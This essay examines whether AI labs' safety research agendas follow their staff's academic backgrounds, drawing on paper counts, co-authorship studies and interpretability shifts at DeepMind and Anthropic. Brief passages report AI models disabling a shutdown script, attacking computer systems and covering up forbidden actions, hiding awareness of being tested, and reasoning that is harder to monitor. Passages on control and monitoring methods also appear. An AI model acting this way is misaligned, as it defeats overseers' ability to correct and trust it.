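| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
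| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that the companies "severely neglect" these risks, but the table supports a milder and more specific criticism. The universities' lead comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. The two groups did equally little on persuasion and flattery. The companies gave hallucinations twice the share the universities did, perhaps because a chatbot that invents facts is a worse product.

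The 4% is also a share of all generative AI papers, including those on making models faster or better at drawing, rather than of safety papers alone. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers it includes counted as safety research. A paper on a model that helps clinicians write up their notes would qualify as medical whether or not it considered the effects of errors in those notes. There was therefore even less published safety research on medicine and finance than the 4% implies.

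The company figure mostly reflects Google's research, because Google and DeepMind together account for 969 of the 1,527 company papers. OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62, so the figure would not change much however much or little those two studied medicine.

Neither the companies nor the universities had any papers on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them. By then, families had sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, claiming that its bots were addictive by design and had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The topic meets the definition of a blind spot because the risk was documented and there were no papers on it, at least among research that the keywords could find.

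### Who writes with whom

Addiction, discrimination and misinformation are closer to the usual subjects of AI ethics than to those of AI safety. If safety and ethics researchers often worked together, safety researchers would hear about these problems from their co-authors.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only their safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and as pure ethics if it matched only their ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". Each group had about 45% of the papers, and 9.5% were mixed. They gave authors the same labels based on their papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. They excluded everyone with only one paper, which reduced the number of authors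 from 20,690 to 4,564.

In the study, 83.1% of the links stayed within one field. Of the links involving safety researchers, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the corresponding figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. These percentages imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the fields.

That arithmetic leaves no room for links to mixed authors, although 51% of the 4,564 regular authors were mixed, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller must have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each one to the nearer field. They probably assigned them, because dropping them would have left no links between the fields, since someone with only pure safety papers can't have written a paper with someone who had only pure ethics papers. The division among authors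 is therefore less clean than 83.1% suggests.

The method is also partly circular. The labels come from the same papers as the links, so two people who write a safety paper together are both more likely to be labelled safety researchers. Some of the separation would therefore appear even if everyone chose co-authors without regard to field. Labelling people by their degrees would avoid this, but nobody has collected the degrees.

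The study's best-known result needs correcting. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels without changing the network, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the routes. The whole network depends on a few well-connected people, and this has little to do with the split between safety and ethics.

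Their measure of distance is more informative. Of all pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The two fields are therefore further apart than chance would make them. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

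These findings aren't specific to the labs. Roytburg and Miller didn't separate authors by employer, and they excluded preprints and company reports, where labs publish a lot of their research. Their map makes it plausible that knowledge spreads slowly between the fields, but it can't show which risks, if any, a lab overlooked.

### How often each field discusses the other

People can read work by colleagues they never write with, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the papers discuss. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher at Google DeepMind. The two researchers collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, some from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers, so the collection includes preprints.

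A language model read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed a paper as "disengagement" if both scores were below 3, and 95.4% of papers fell into that group.

| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
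| Never mentions it | 75% | 60% |
| Mentions it but goes no further | 21% | 34% |
| Connects the two fields' concerns without discussing the other's positions | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Discusses the other's positions and combines the two | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Discusses the other's positions mainly to reject them | 1.5% | 0.3% |

"Disengagement" sounds like a refusal to talk, which is harsher than what the scores measure. A paper on how a language model does addition, for example, has no obvious reason to discuss discrimination in hiring. Judging whether 95.4% is high would require the same figure for two other neighbouring fields, which the study doesn't include.

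The model's scoring was only moderately reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations where the scores differed and changed some of their own scores, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The 272 papers included only 100 from the disengaged group. If the model had wrongly placed 2% of that group, about 67 more papers would belong with the 163 that did engage. The disengaged share would still be above 93%, so the main finding would still hold.

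The two fields have more subjects in common than these numbers show. Researchers in both study how to explain a model's decisions, what is wrong with current benchmarks, and how people misuse AI. The fields overlap most on human values. Roughly a third of the papers that discussed the other field's positions dealt with moral reasoning or with training models on human preferences, compared with about a tenth of the papers that didn't. The fields overlap very little on engineering. None of the papers that discussed the other field's positions dealt with robustness, compared with a fifth of those that didn't.

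Safety teams can miss relevant findings published in another field. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites several papers which found that toxic-language filters, and some alignment training, harm minority users, especially speakers of African American English. For example, a filter that mistakes the dialect for abuse would block harmless messages. The researchers framed and published these findings as ethics, although a safety team would want to know whether its own filter had this problem. Of the 254 papers on race that Silva and Oduro identified, only 3 described the harm as a safety problem.

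Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that some of the tension between the fields may come from the different disciplines they draw on, but leave the question open because their data don't include academic degrees.

### The gaps in late 2026

The two counts that report company papers separately end in July 2024 and March 2025. Three newer sources help update them. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers published from 2020 to 2025 by authors from any institution, and found 2,182 on safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for keywords in conference papers and in the documents that seven AI developers publish about their models. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe two years of research by Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team.

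| Subject | In the earlier counts | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of untrusted models | No papers from the three labs | Filled at Google DeepMind |
| Manipulation | 6 company papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | Partly filled at Google DeepMind |
| Emotional dependence | No papers | Partly filled at OpenAI |
| Loss of skills | Not counted | Open, with a few experiments |
| Interactions between AI systems | No papers found, though DeepMind had some | Open in published work |
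| Discrimination | Mainly university papers | In the labs' model documents, but rarely in safety papers |
| Medicine and finance | 9 company papers each | No new count |

Control research, which aims to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, has changed the most. For example, a developer might use a weaker, trusted model to check a stronger model's code for hidden back doors. Delaney and colleagues predicted that the labs would take up control research if outside researchers showed it was promising. Google DeepMind has since published a plan for control and built monitoring into the AI agents it uses internally.

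Silva and Oduro found only two papers on control and one on biological risk among the 2,182, even though the labs have been hiring biologists to test for that risk. Conference papers are evidently a poor guide to the work done inside a lab, and a low count alone does not show that the labs neglected a topic.

Google DeepMind has also made harmful manipulation a category in its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and how it responds when it finds them. A partner team produced the tests for manipulation, so counting only the staff on Shah and Farquhar's team would miss the people who did most to fill this gap. Because the framework is about severe risks, it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that talks someone into an unnecessary purchase, and that kind of commercial persuasion was part of what worried Strauss and colleagues.

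OpenAI has done some research on emotional dependence. In a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT over four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. This doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonely, because lonely people may use it more. OpenAI has since begun testing its models in long simulated conversations about mental health, with advice from clinicians.

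The wider research community has hardly taken up these subjects. Chalkidis and Søgaard found 10 papers on cognitive or mental health among about 18,000 at the main AI conferences in 2025. Over the period from 2022, they found two on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop practising once an AI system does the work. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they may have missed papers that used other terms, but probably not hundreds.

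There is already evidence that deskilling deserves more study. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, those with an AI assistant did better at data science tasks that were new to them, but afterwards they were worse at answering technical questions about those skills and more confident in the AI. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic and a co-author studied 52 novice programmers and found that those who had used an assistant understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it. Another study found that doctors became worse at colonoscopies after they had got used to working with AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard found little about deskilling in the documents that developers published with their models up to 2025.

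There is still little research on interactions between AI systems. Silva and Oduro counted 19 papers on the subject out of 2,182, under 1%. Of the 163 papers in which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found real engagement between safety and ethics, six dealt with the combined effects of many systems. Shah and Farquhar list no research programme on the subject, although other groups at Google DeepMind may have one. Delaney and colleagues expected roughly this. They thought the subject would become more relevant as companies released AI agents, but that it would often be unclear which company was to blame when several companies' agents failed together.

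The evidence on discrimination seems to conflict. Silva and Oduro found that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and that none named Black communities. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern in developers' model documents all along. Much of the conflict comes from definitions, because Silva and Oduro deliberately classed most research on social bias as ethics rather than safety. The labs draw a similar line in their own policies. They test for biased answers, but most of the frameworks that determine when a developer must hold back a model have no threshold for discrimination. Silva and Oduro note two exceptions, from the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere.

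Safety researchers still seldom study people. Only 1.1% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection involved a study with human participants, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers. Only 0.8% of the safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of the ethics papers. In 2019, Irving and Askell had asked for far more experiments on people. Google DeepMind has published at least one, in which people checked facts with help from an AI system. Showing them evidence that the AI had found helped a lot. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, and their accuracy fell.

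The same group at Google DeepMind spends most of its effort on experiments with debate, the method Irving and Askell had wanted psychologists to work on. As of July 2026, the group had not published these experiments.

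## Whether training backgrounds explain the research agendas

If training backgrounds explain research agendas, a lab with the same money, models and competitors, but with safety staff trained in other subjects, would have studied different things. If so, an Anthropic that had started with nine experimental psychologists instead of nine physicists would, for example, have published less on interpretability and more on how people judge what an AI system tells them. Finding physicists and scaling research at the same company doesn't establish this, because a company that had already decided to scale up its models would have wanted people who enjoyed that work.

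The size of the difference matters too. If *p* is the share of a lab's work on a topic, and *q* is the share that topic would have had with other staff, the distance between the two agendas is

D = ½ Σ|p − q|

where the sum runs over all topics. D is the share of the work that would have gone to a different topic. Say a lab spends 50% of its effort on interpretability, 40% on human feedback and 10% on experiments with people, and psychologists would have made that 30%, 40% and 30%. Then D = ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, or a fifth of the work. Replacing nine physicists with nine other physicists would also change something, so D is almost never zero. The claim is interesting only if changing people's subjects moves the agenda further than changing the people does. Nobody can observe *q*, so all the evidence is indirect.

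### Tools, recruits and standards of evidence

Researchers often pick problems that suit the tools they already have. DeepMind's team, for example, left out human oversight because it was hard to build in a gridworld. Google DeepMind's interpretability group has made choosing problems this way a policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that people in their field have developed "valuable skills, tools, and tastes", and that they look for important safety problems where those give them an advantage.

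Scientists elsewhere are also reluctant to change research topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) studied how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. He found that it took a large amount of funding to get a scientist to change topics even slightly.

But the tools that matter may not come from a degree. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind group, studied mathematics, and Chris Olah has no degree. Both learned interpretability by doing it, as nearly everyone in such a young field had to. A count of degrees would put them in different categories, though they have much the same tools.

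Teams can also keep the same mix of backgrounds by hiring people who resemble them, as Anthropic's founders did when they recruited their friends. The evidence from DeepMind is mixed. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that they are not looking for one "type". In a job posting from the same month, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), Google DeepMind asks for three years of software or machine learning work and a degree in computer science or a related field, or equivalent practical experience. A historian could therefore qualify, but only with prior technical experience.

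The team also selects for beliefs. In its 2025 hiring round, it looked for applicants who understood why people work on alignment, though it didn't expect them to have read hundreds of papers on the subject. A biologist who shared the concern about alignment would presumably do better than a computer scientist who dismissed it.

Training might matter most by shaping what people accept as evidence. Nanda and colleagues admit that they and their field are strongly biased towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques that are intellectually satisfying. They also suspect that researchers do more curiosity-driven science than its value justifies, because many find it the most appealing kind of work.

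DeepMind's wider safety team favors quantitative measures. Shah and Farquhar recommend rough ones for difficult concepts, because they make it easy to decide questions that would previously have required subject experts. For example, the team helped to build an index of overall AI capability, which it uses to decide which models most need a safety assessment. This is a sensible way to sort a long list of models, but it could lead the team to give less weight to risks that are hard to score. A team of anthropologists would probably be more suspicious of the index, while a team of economists might favor it even more.

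### How DeepMind's team sets its priorities

The best direct evidence comes from Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team and described how it chooses projects when the company was hiring in early 2025. He generally lets people choose their own topics if they can convince him that the project has a decent "theory of change" (a plausible account of how it would reduce harm) and can find enough collaborators. Managers assign somewhat more of the work on Frontier Safety, which covers the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Shah concludes that priorities depend on the "expertise, skills and views of individuals on the team".

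This comes close to saying that different staff would have produced a different agenda, but only expertise and skills are likely to come from someone's training. Staff can get their views from anywhere, including from Shah. He guessed that his own views drove roughly half of the team's priorities, through his formal authority, persuasion and other people's deference, though he called the number "completely made up".

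Even as a guess, it changes what we can learn from counting backgrounds. The team had 30 to 50 people a few months earlier, so if one person accounts for half of the priorities, each of the others accounts for 1% to 1.7% on average. Ten psychologists on a team of 50 would be 20% of the staff but have about 10% of the influence, unless they won over the leader. The diversity index weights everyone equally, so it could rise a lot while the agenda hardly changed. The training of the leader, a computer scientist, may matter more than the team's composition.

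Shah's views on what his team should work on have also changed, with no change in his degree. He used to think the team should work on whatever seemed most important, since it could do most things better than other groups. His example was the team's explanation of grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. By 2025 he preferred work that Google would eventually need to build into its own practice, or work that only a big lab could do because it required huge amounts of computation, the best models or confidential knowledge. If someone wanted to do other important work, he was more likely to suggest an outside collaboration.

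He based part of his reasoning on Google's computer systems, which he wrote make everything "medium hard", including tasks that would be easy on a single machine and tasks that would be impossible elsewhere. Small experiments are therefore slower at Google than at a university, which he took as another reason to do large ones. Psychologists at Google would have had the same computers, though they might have needed them less.

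### Incentives, access and a shared movement

Delaney and colleagues tried to explain the labs' research by looking at whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They did not consider the staff. Training on human feedback, the largest category in their count of papers, does well on this test because it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult its users.

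Research on debate fits the incentive explanation less well. Delaney and colleagues thought debate was too undeveloped to help with current products, but DeepMind's oversight researchers have kept working on it. Geoffrey Irving brought the idea there from OpenAI, so his influence seems to explain the work better than an incentive does. Irving is a computer scientist, though, and he wanted to bring in psychologists.

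In a footnote, Delaney and colleagues explain why they left out the values of employees and leaders. Reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three labs, but it is unclear how that motive would lead someone to choose one category of research over another. The same problem applies to degrees. A physics doctorate might lead someone to interpretability, scaling or neither, so an explanation based on degrees doesn't predict much about which research they will choose.

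Strauss and colleagues emphasise that AI companies have records of how people use their products but also have an economic reason not to look for harm in those records, or not to publish what they find. University researchers have a weaker incentive to avoid the subject but can't see the records. That could explain why both groups published so little about persuasion, whatever their members' academic backgrounds. Strauss and colleagues also found that the companies' occasional risk reports dealt almost entirely with malicious users and left out harm from ordinary commercial use. They noted that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered people who used Anthropic's app but not business customers who connected to the model directly. Anthropic's researchers presumably had the skills to analyse either group, so commercial or contractual reasons seem a likelier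 explanation for the omission than a gap in their education.

Access to large models explains some of the agenda but not the early interest in interpretability. Delaney and colleagues point out that universities may be particularly well placed to do this research, since it doesn't require the largest models and produces publishable papers, yet Anthropic still did a great deal of it.

A shared intellectual movement might explain the research agendas better than training backgrounds do. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the field produces and spreads its ideas, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the long-term future and human extinction merged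 into one community, whose members then spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The study is qualitative and doesn't compare labs or record degrees, but it describes how a physicist, a mathematician and someone who left university could come to share a research programme, which a table of degrees can't show.

Insiders have made similar complaints. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher attributed the emphasis on theories of change and comparative advantage partly to effective altruism, and thought it steered people away from the open-ended curiosity behind major discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A third, a long-standing sceptic who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah for the field's long commitment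 to his approach. The sceptic had an existing position to defend, and nobody in the exchange mentioned anyone's academic background.

DeepMind's history complicates this explanation. Responding to the charge that labs do safety research for show, Shah notes that the company's founders were interested in the safety of artificial general intelligence in 2010, before anyone had coined the term "effective altruism". The movement therefore can't have prompted the founders' interest, though it may have influenced how the later team pursued it.

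The movement also makes counts of degrees harder to interpret. If it attracts mainly students of mathematics and computer science, labs that hire from it will have many people from those subjects and an agenda that reflects the movement. A researcher who looked only at degrees would then attribute the agenda to computer science training when it came from shared beliefs.

### Hiring that follows the agenda

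A lab may also choose its topics first and then look for suitable people. Google DeepMind advertised for applied interpretability researchers when it was forming a subteam that would use models' internal workings to make them safer in production. Its ideal candidate had experience in machine learning engineering and some hands-on interpretability research. An outsider would later have seen engineers doing engineering work and might have concluded that they had chosen it, although the lab had chosen the work before hiring them.

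OpenAI held talks with the startup Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If a chief executive buys a company because he likes its research, the new staff will match the lab's new agenda without having caused it.

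When the research agenda changes, the order of events can help separate these explanations. If academic training drives the agenda, staff with new backgrounds should usually arrive before the new topics. If hiring follows the agenda, they should arrive afterwards. If results, incentives or new models are responsible, existing staff should switch topics.

### DeepMind gives up on sparse autoencoders

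Much of DeepMind's interpretability research in 2024 was on sparse autoencoders. When a language model reads a word, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite each list *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, each *f* measures how strongly that concept is present, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards the network for reproducing *x* accurately while keeping nearly all the *f*s at zero. If this worked perfectly, a researcher could read a model's state as a short list of concepts.

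For a long time the group judged its progress by how accurately the dictionary reproduced the activations for a given number of entries. Nanda and colleagues later called this a significant tactical error. Accuracy improved, but they didn't know how much they needed or what a small remaining error meant. They felt that in the first six months after Anthropic made the method popular in 2023, they had learned little about whether it could do what they wanted.

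Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector hadn't seen in training. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, one of the simplest methods available. A probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The probes did better and needed little compute, so in March 2025 the group announced that it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

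Two MIT researchers led a study with much the same result (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025), though it wasn't independent of the DeepMind group, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors. The team tested detectors built on sparse autoencoders with scarce data, unbalanced data, wrong labels and unfamiliar examples, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. The autoencoders at first seemed useful for spotting poor-quality datasets, but simple methods worked for that too.

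The group's change of strategy doesn't seem to have followed a change in its members' training. Eight people wrote up the negative results in March, and six of them, including Nanda, were also among the eight listed on the group's explanation of its new strategy that December. One of the two additions was Josh Engels of the MIT study. An author list isn't a staff list, but these two show a stable group that changed its methods after a bad result and added someone who had already worked with two of its members on a similar result.

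Nanda's change of mind was larger than the change of method. He once hoped the field would let people understand deeply and reliably what an AI system is thinking, but he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that this most ambitious version of it is probably dead. He had the same mathematics degree throughout, so it can't explain both views.

Mathematical training may help to explain why the group spent so long on dictionaries, if mathematicians are especially fond of elegant decompositions. But Nanda and colleagues describe the taste for complex methods as a bias of the whole field. They give an example in which advanced tools weren't needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving mathematics problems, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that two conflicting instructions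 were the cause. After they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same evidence. He now thinks that he and much of the field misread the famous examples of superposition. Many of them came from an old image model, and he attributes these to flaws in the network's design. He says that ordinary improvements make 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Like the DeepMind group, he doubts that researchers need a second network to untangle the first, but he thinks they can understand the first one directly. People from the same small research tradition can evidently read the same evidence and disagree about the future of their field.

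### DeepMind's turn to production

By July 2026 the wider safety team had also changed direction. It used to favour conceptual approaches that might work for superhuman systems, and avoided working on the day-to-day priorities of Google's Gemini models because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. Shah and Farquhar describe a newer area called Deep Alignment, in which researchers work closely with the Gemini teams to get safer training methods into the product.

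They give three reasons. Today's models are probably similar to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, so progress on them should carry over. Choices made now may affect how later systems turn out. And if Gemini models are soon driving AI research themselves, they are the ones that need to be aligned. All three reasons concern the state of AI, and an engineer, a physicist or a philosopher could have found them convincing.

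The staffing evidence is less clear here than for the sparse autoencoders. Shah led the team throughout, and he and Farquhar say that its thinking about research has mostly stayed the same since 2025. However, the team had planned to hire mainly engineers at first that year, so it may well have had more engineers by the time it turned to production. Someone who thinks training shapes research agendas could argue that the engineers led the team to focus more on engineering.

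The order of events counts against this, because the plan came before the recruits. In the same post that advertised for those engineers, Shah wrote that he hoped safeguards based on models' internal workings would be ready for Google to deploy by the end of 2025. He also wrote that the biggest change in the team's plans was more work on monitoring, especially of models' written reasoning. The recruits may still have helped the plan go further than he expected.

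### Anthropic's interpretability team

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the previous year the team had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

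One reason was that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason was that Claude and other systems had seriously misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Someone then had to find out what the model had been "thinking", a natural job for people who study models' internal workings.

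The research had changed before the announcement. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to translate activations into ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, but they became more informative as it went on. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped to show that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning this in its output.

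Subhash Kantamneni was at MIT when he and Engels published their doubts about sparse autoencoders. By 2026 Kantamneni was at Anthropic and Engels was at DeepMind, so both labs had hired a critic of the older method. Engels joined people at DeepMind who already shared his doubts, which makes Kantamneni's move the better evidence that new hires influence research agendas. Kantamneni is known to have brought a research result with him, which would not show up in a count of degrees.

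Anthropic also kept some of the same researchers as its agenda changed. Jack Lindsey, who trained as a neuroscientist, was first author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study that tried to trace a model's mechanisms. Joshua Batson, Emmanuel Ameisen and Adam Pearce worked on both that study and the translation method. Lindsey already had his neuroscience training when he was tracing circuits, so it probably doesn't by itself explain the team's new interest in describing a model's thinking at several levels, even though neuroscience also moves between cells, circuits and behaviour. The translation paper has 20 authors, and nobody has published the academic backgrounds of the whole team before and after the change.

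In none of these cases did a documented change in people's academic subjects precede the change in agenda. That counts against training as the trigger, but training and experience may still limit what a team can work on next. When the DeepMind group gave up on its dictionaries, it looked for other problems where people who understood the inside of a model would have an advantage, and Anthropic's team did much the same.

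### Outsiders and mixed teams

Better evidence on whether new people bring new problems comes from the life sciences. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after an eminent scientist died early, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on a different body of earlier work and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. So the people who dominate a field affect its direction, at least partly by discouraging others from entering.

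Economists can use researchers' deaths to study how individuals affect a research agenda, because the agenda didn't cause the deaths. Resignations from AI labs are much less useful for this. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI after disagreements over the company's priorities, so a change in agenda may have caused his departure rather than resulted from it.

Researchers who work on problems outside their own field may matter more than teams with mixed backgrounds. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact and emerge with scientific outsiders from distant disciplines* (Shi and Evans, 2023) analysed tens of millions of papers and patents. It found that surprising advances came most often from researchers in one field who solved a problem for an audience in a distant one, and less often from teams with mixed backgrounds. If that holds for AI safety, a psychology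 department that publishes in safety venues could do more than the same psychologists spread among a lab's engineers. However, the study measured surprise and citations, and a team can choose an unusual problem without writing a surprising or highly cited paper.

### Why three labs can't settle the matter

Even with a perfect record of everyone's degrees, there would be too few labs to compare. Suppose someone ranks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by their share of physicists and again by their share of papers on interpretability, and the two rankings match exactly. Three labs can be ordered in only six ways, so the rankings would match by chance one time in six, or about 17% of the time. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 5%.

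| Labs compared | Possible orders | Chance of an exact match by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% |

Searching many topics for a link to physics makes a chance match more likely. If the 11 categories that Delaney and colleagues used vary independently, the probability that at least one ranking would match the physicists' by luck is 1 − (5/6)¹¹, or about 87%.

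Adding more years provides little extra evidence because observations of the same lab are not independent. Anthropic in 2024, for example, is largely the same organisation as Anthropic in 2022. Three labs in three periods give nine observations, but if the correlation between periods at the same lab is 0.8, these are equivalent to only about 9/(1 + 2 × 0.8) = 3.5 independent ones. The true figure is lower still because the labs also hire each other's staff and read each other's papers. There are also at least four rival explanations to separate, and only three labs.

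### A study that could

A better study would follow people and teams instead of labs. Each lab would record what its safety researchers had studied and worked on before they arrived, which projects they proposed, and which ones a manager assigned. These records would have to include unpublished projects. An analyst could then compare teams that gained a psychologist with similar teams that gained another computer scientist at about the same time. If the share of projects involving human participants rose from 10% to 25% in the first group and from 10% to 18% in the second, the psychologists would account for the extra 7 percentage points.

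That comparison fails if managers send psychologists to the teams that were already planning experiments on people. Random assignment would solve this. Organisers of a research programme could draw lots to form some teams of three machine learning researchers and others of two machine learning researchers and a psychologist. All teams would get the same mentors, models and budget, and would write a proposal for a safety project of their choice. Readers who didn't know the makeup of the teams would then sort the proposals by topic.

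The required size depends on the effect. Suppose 20% of the ordinary teams and 40% of the mixed ones would propose an experiment on people. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, the study needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 79

teams of each kind, or 474 people in all. DeepMind's safety team supervised around 50 outside researchers in a year, so it would need more than nine years to run this alone. Several labs and fellowship programmes could do it together much faster, especially if the teams only had to write proposals over a weekend.

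With little extra work, the same study could test commercial pressure as a rival explanation. The organisers would tell half of the teams of each kind, chosen at random, that their results had to be useful in a product within six months. If that instruction changed more proposals than the psychologists did, commercial pressure would be the better explanation, at least for people who had just met and had a weekend to decide.
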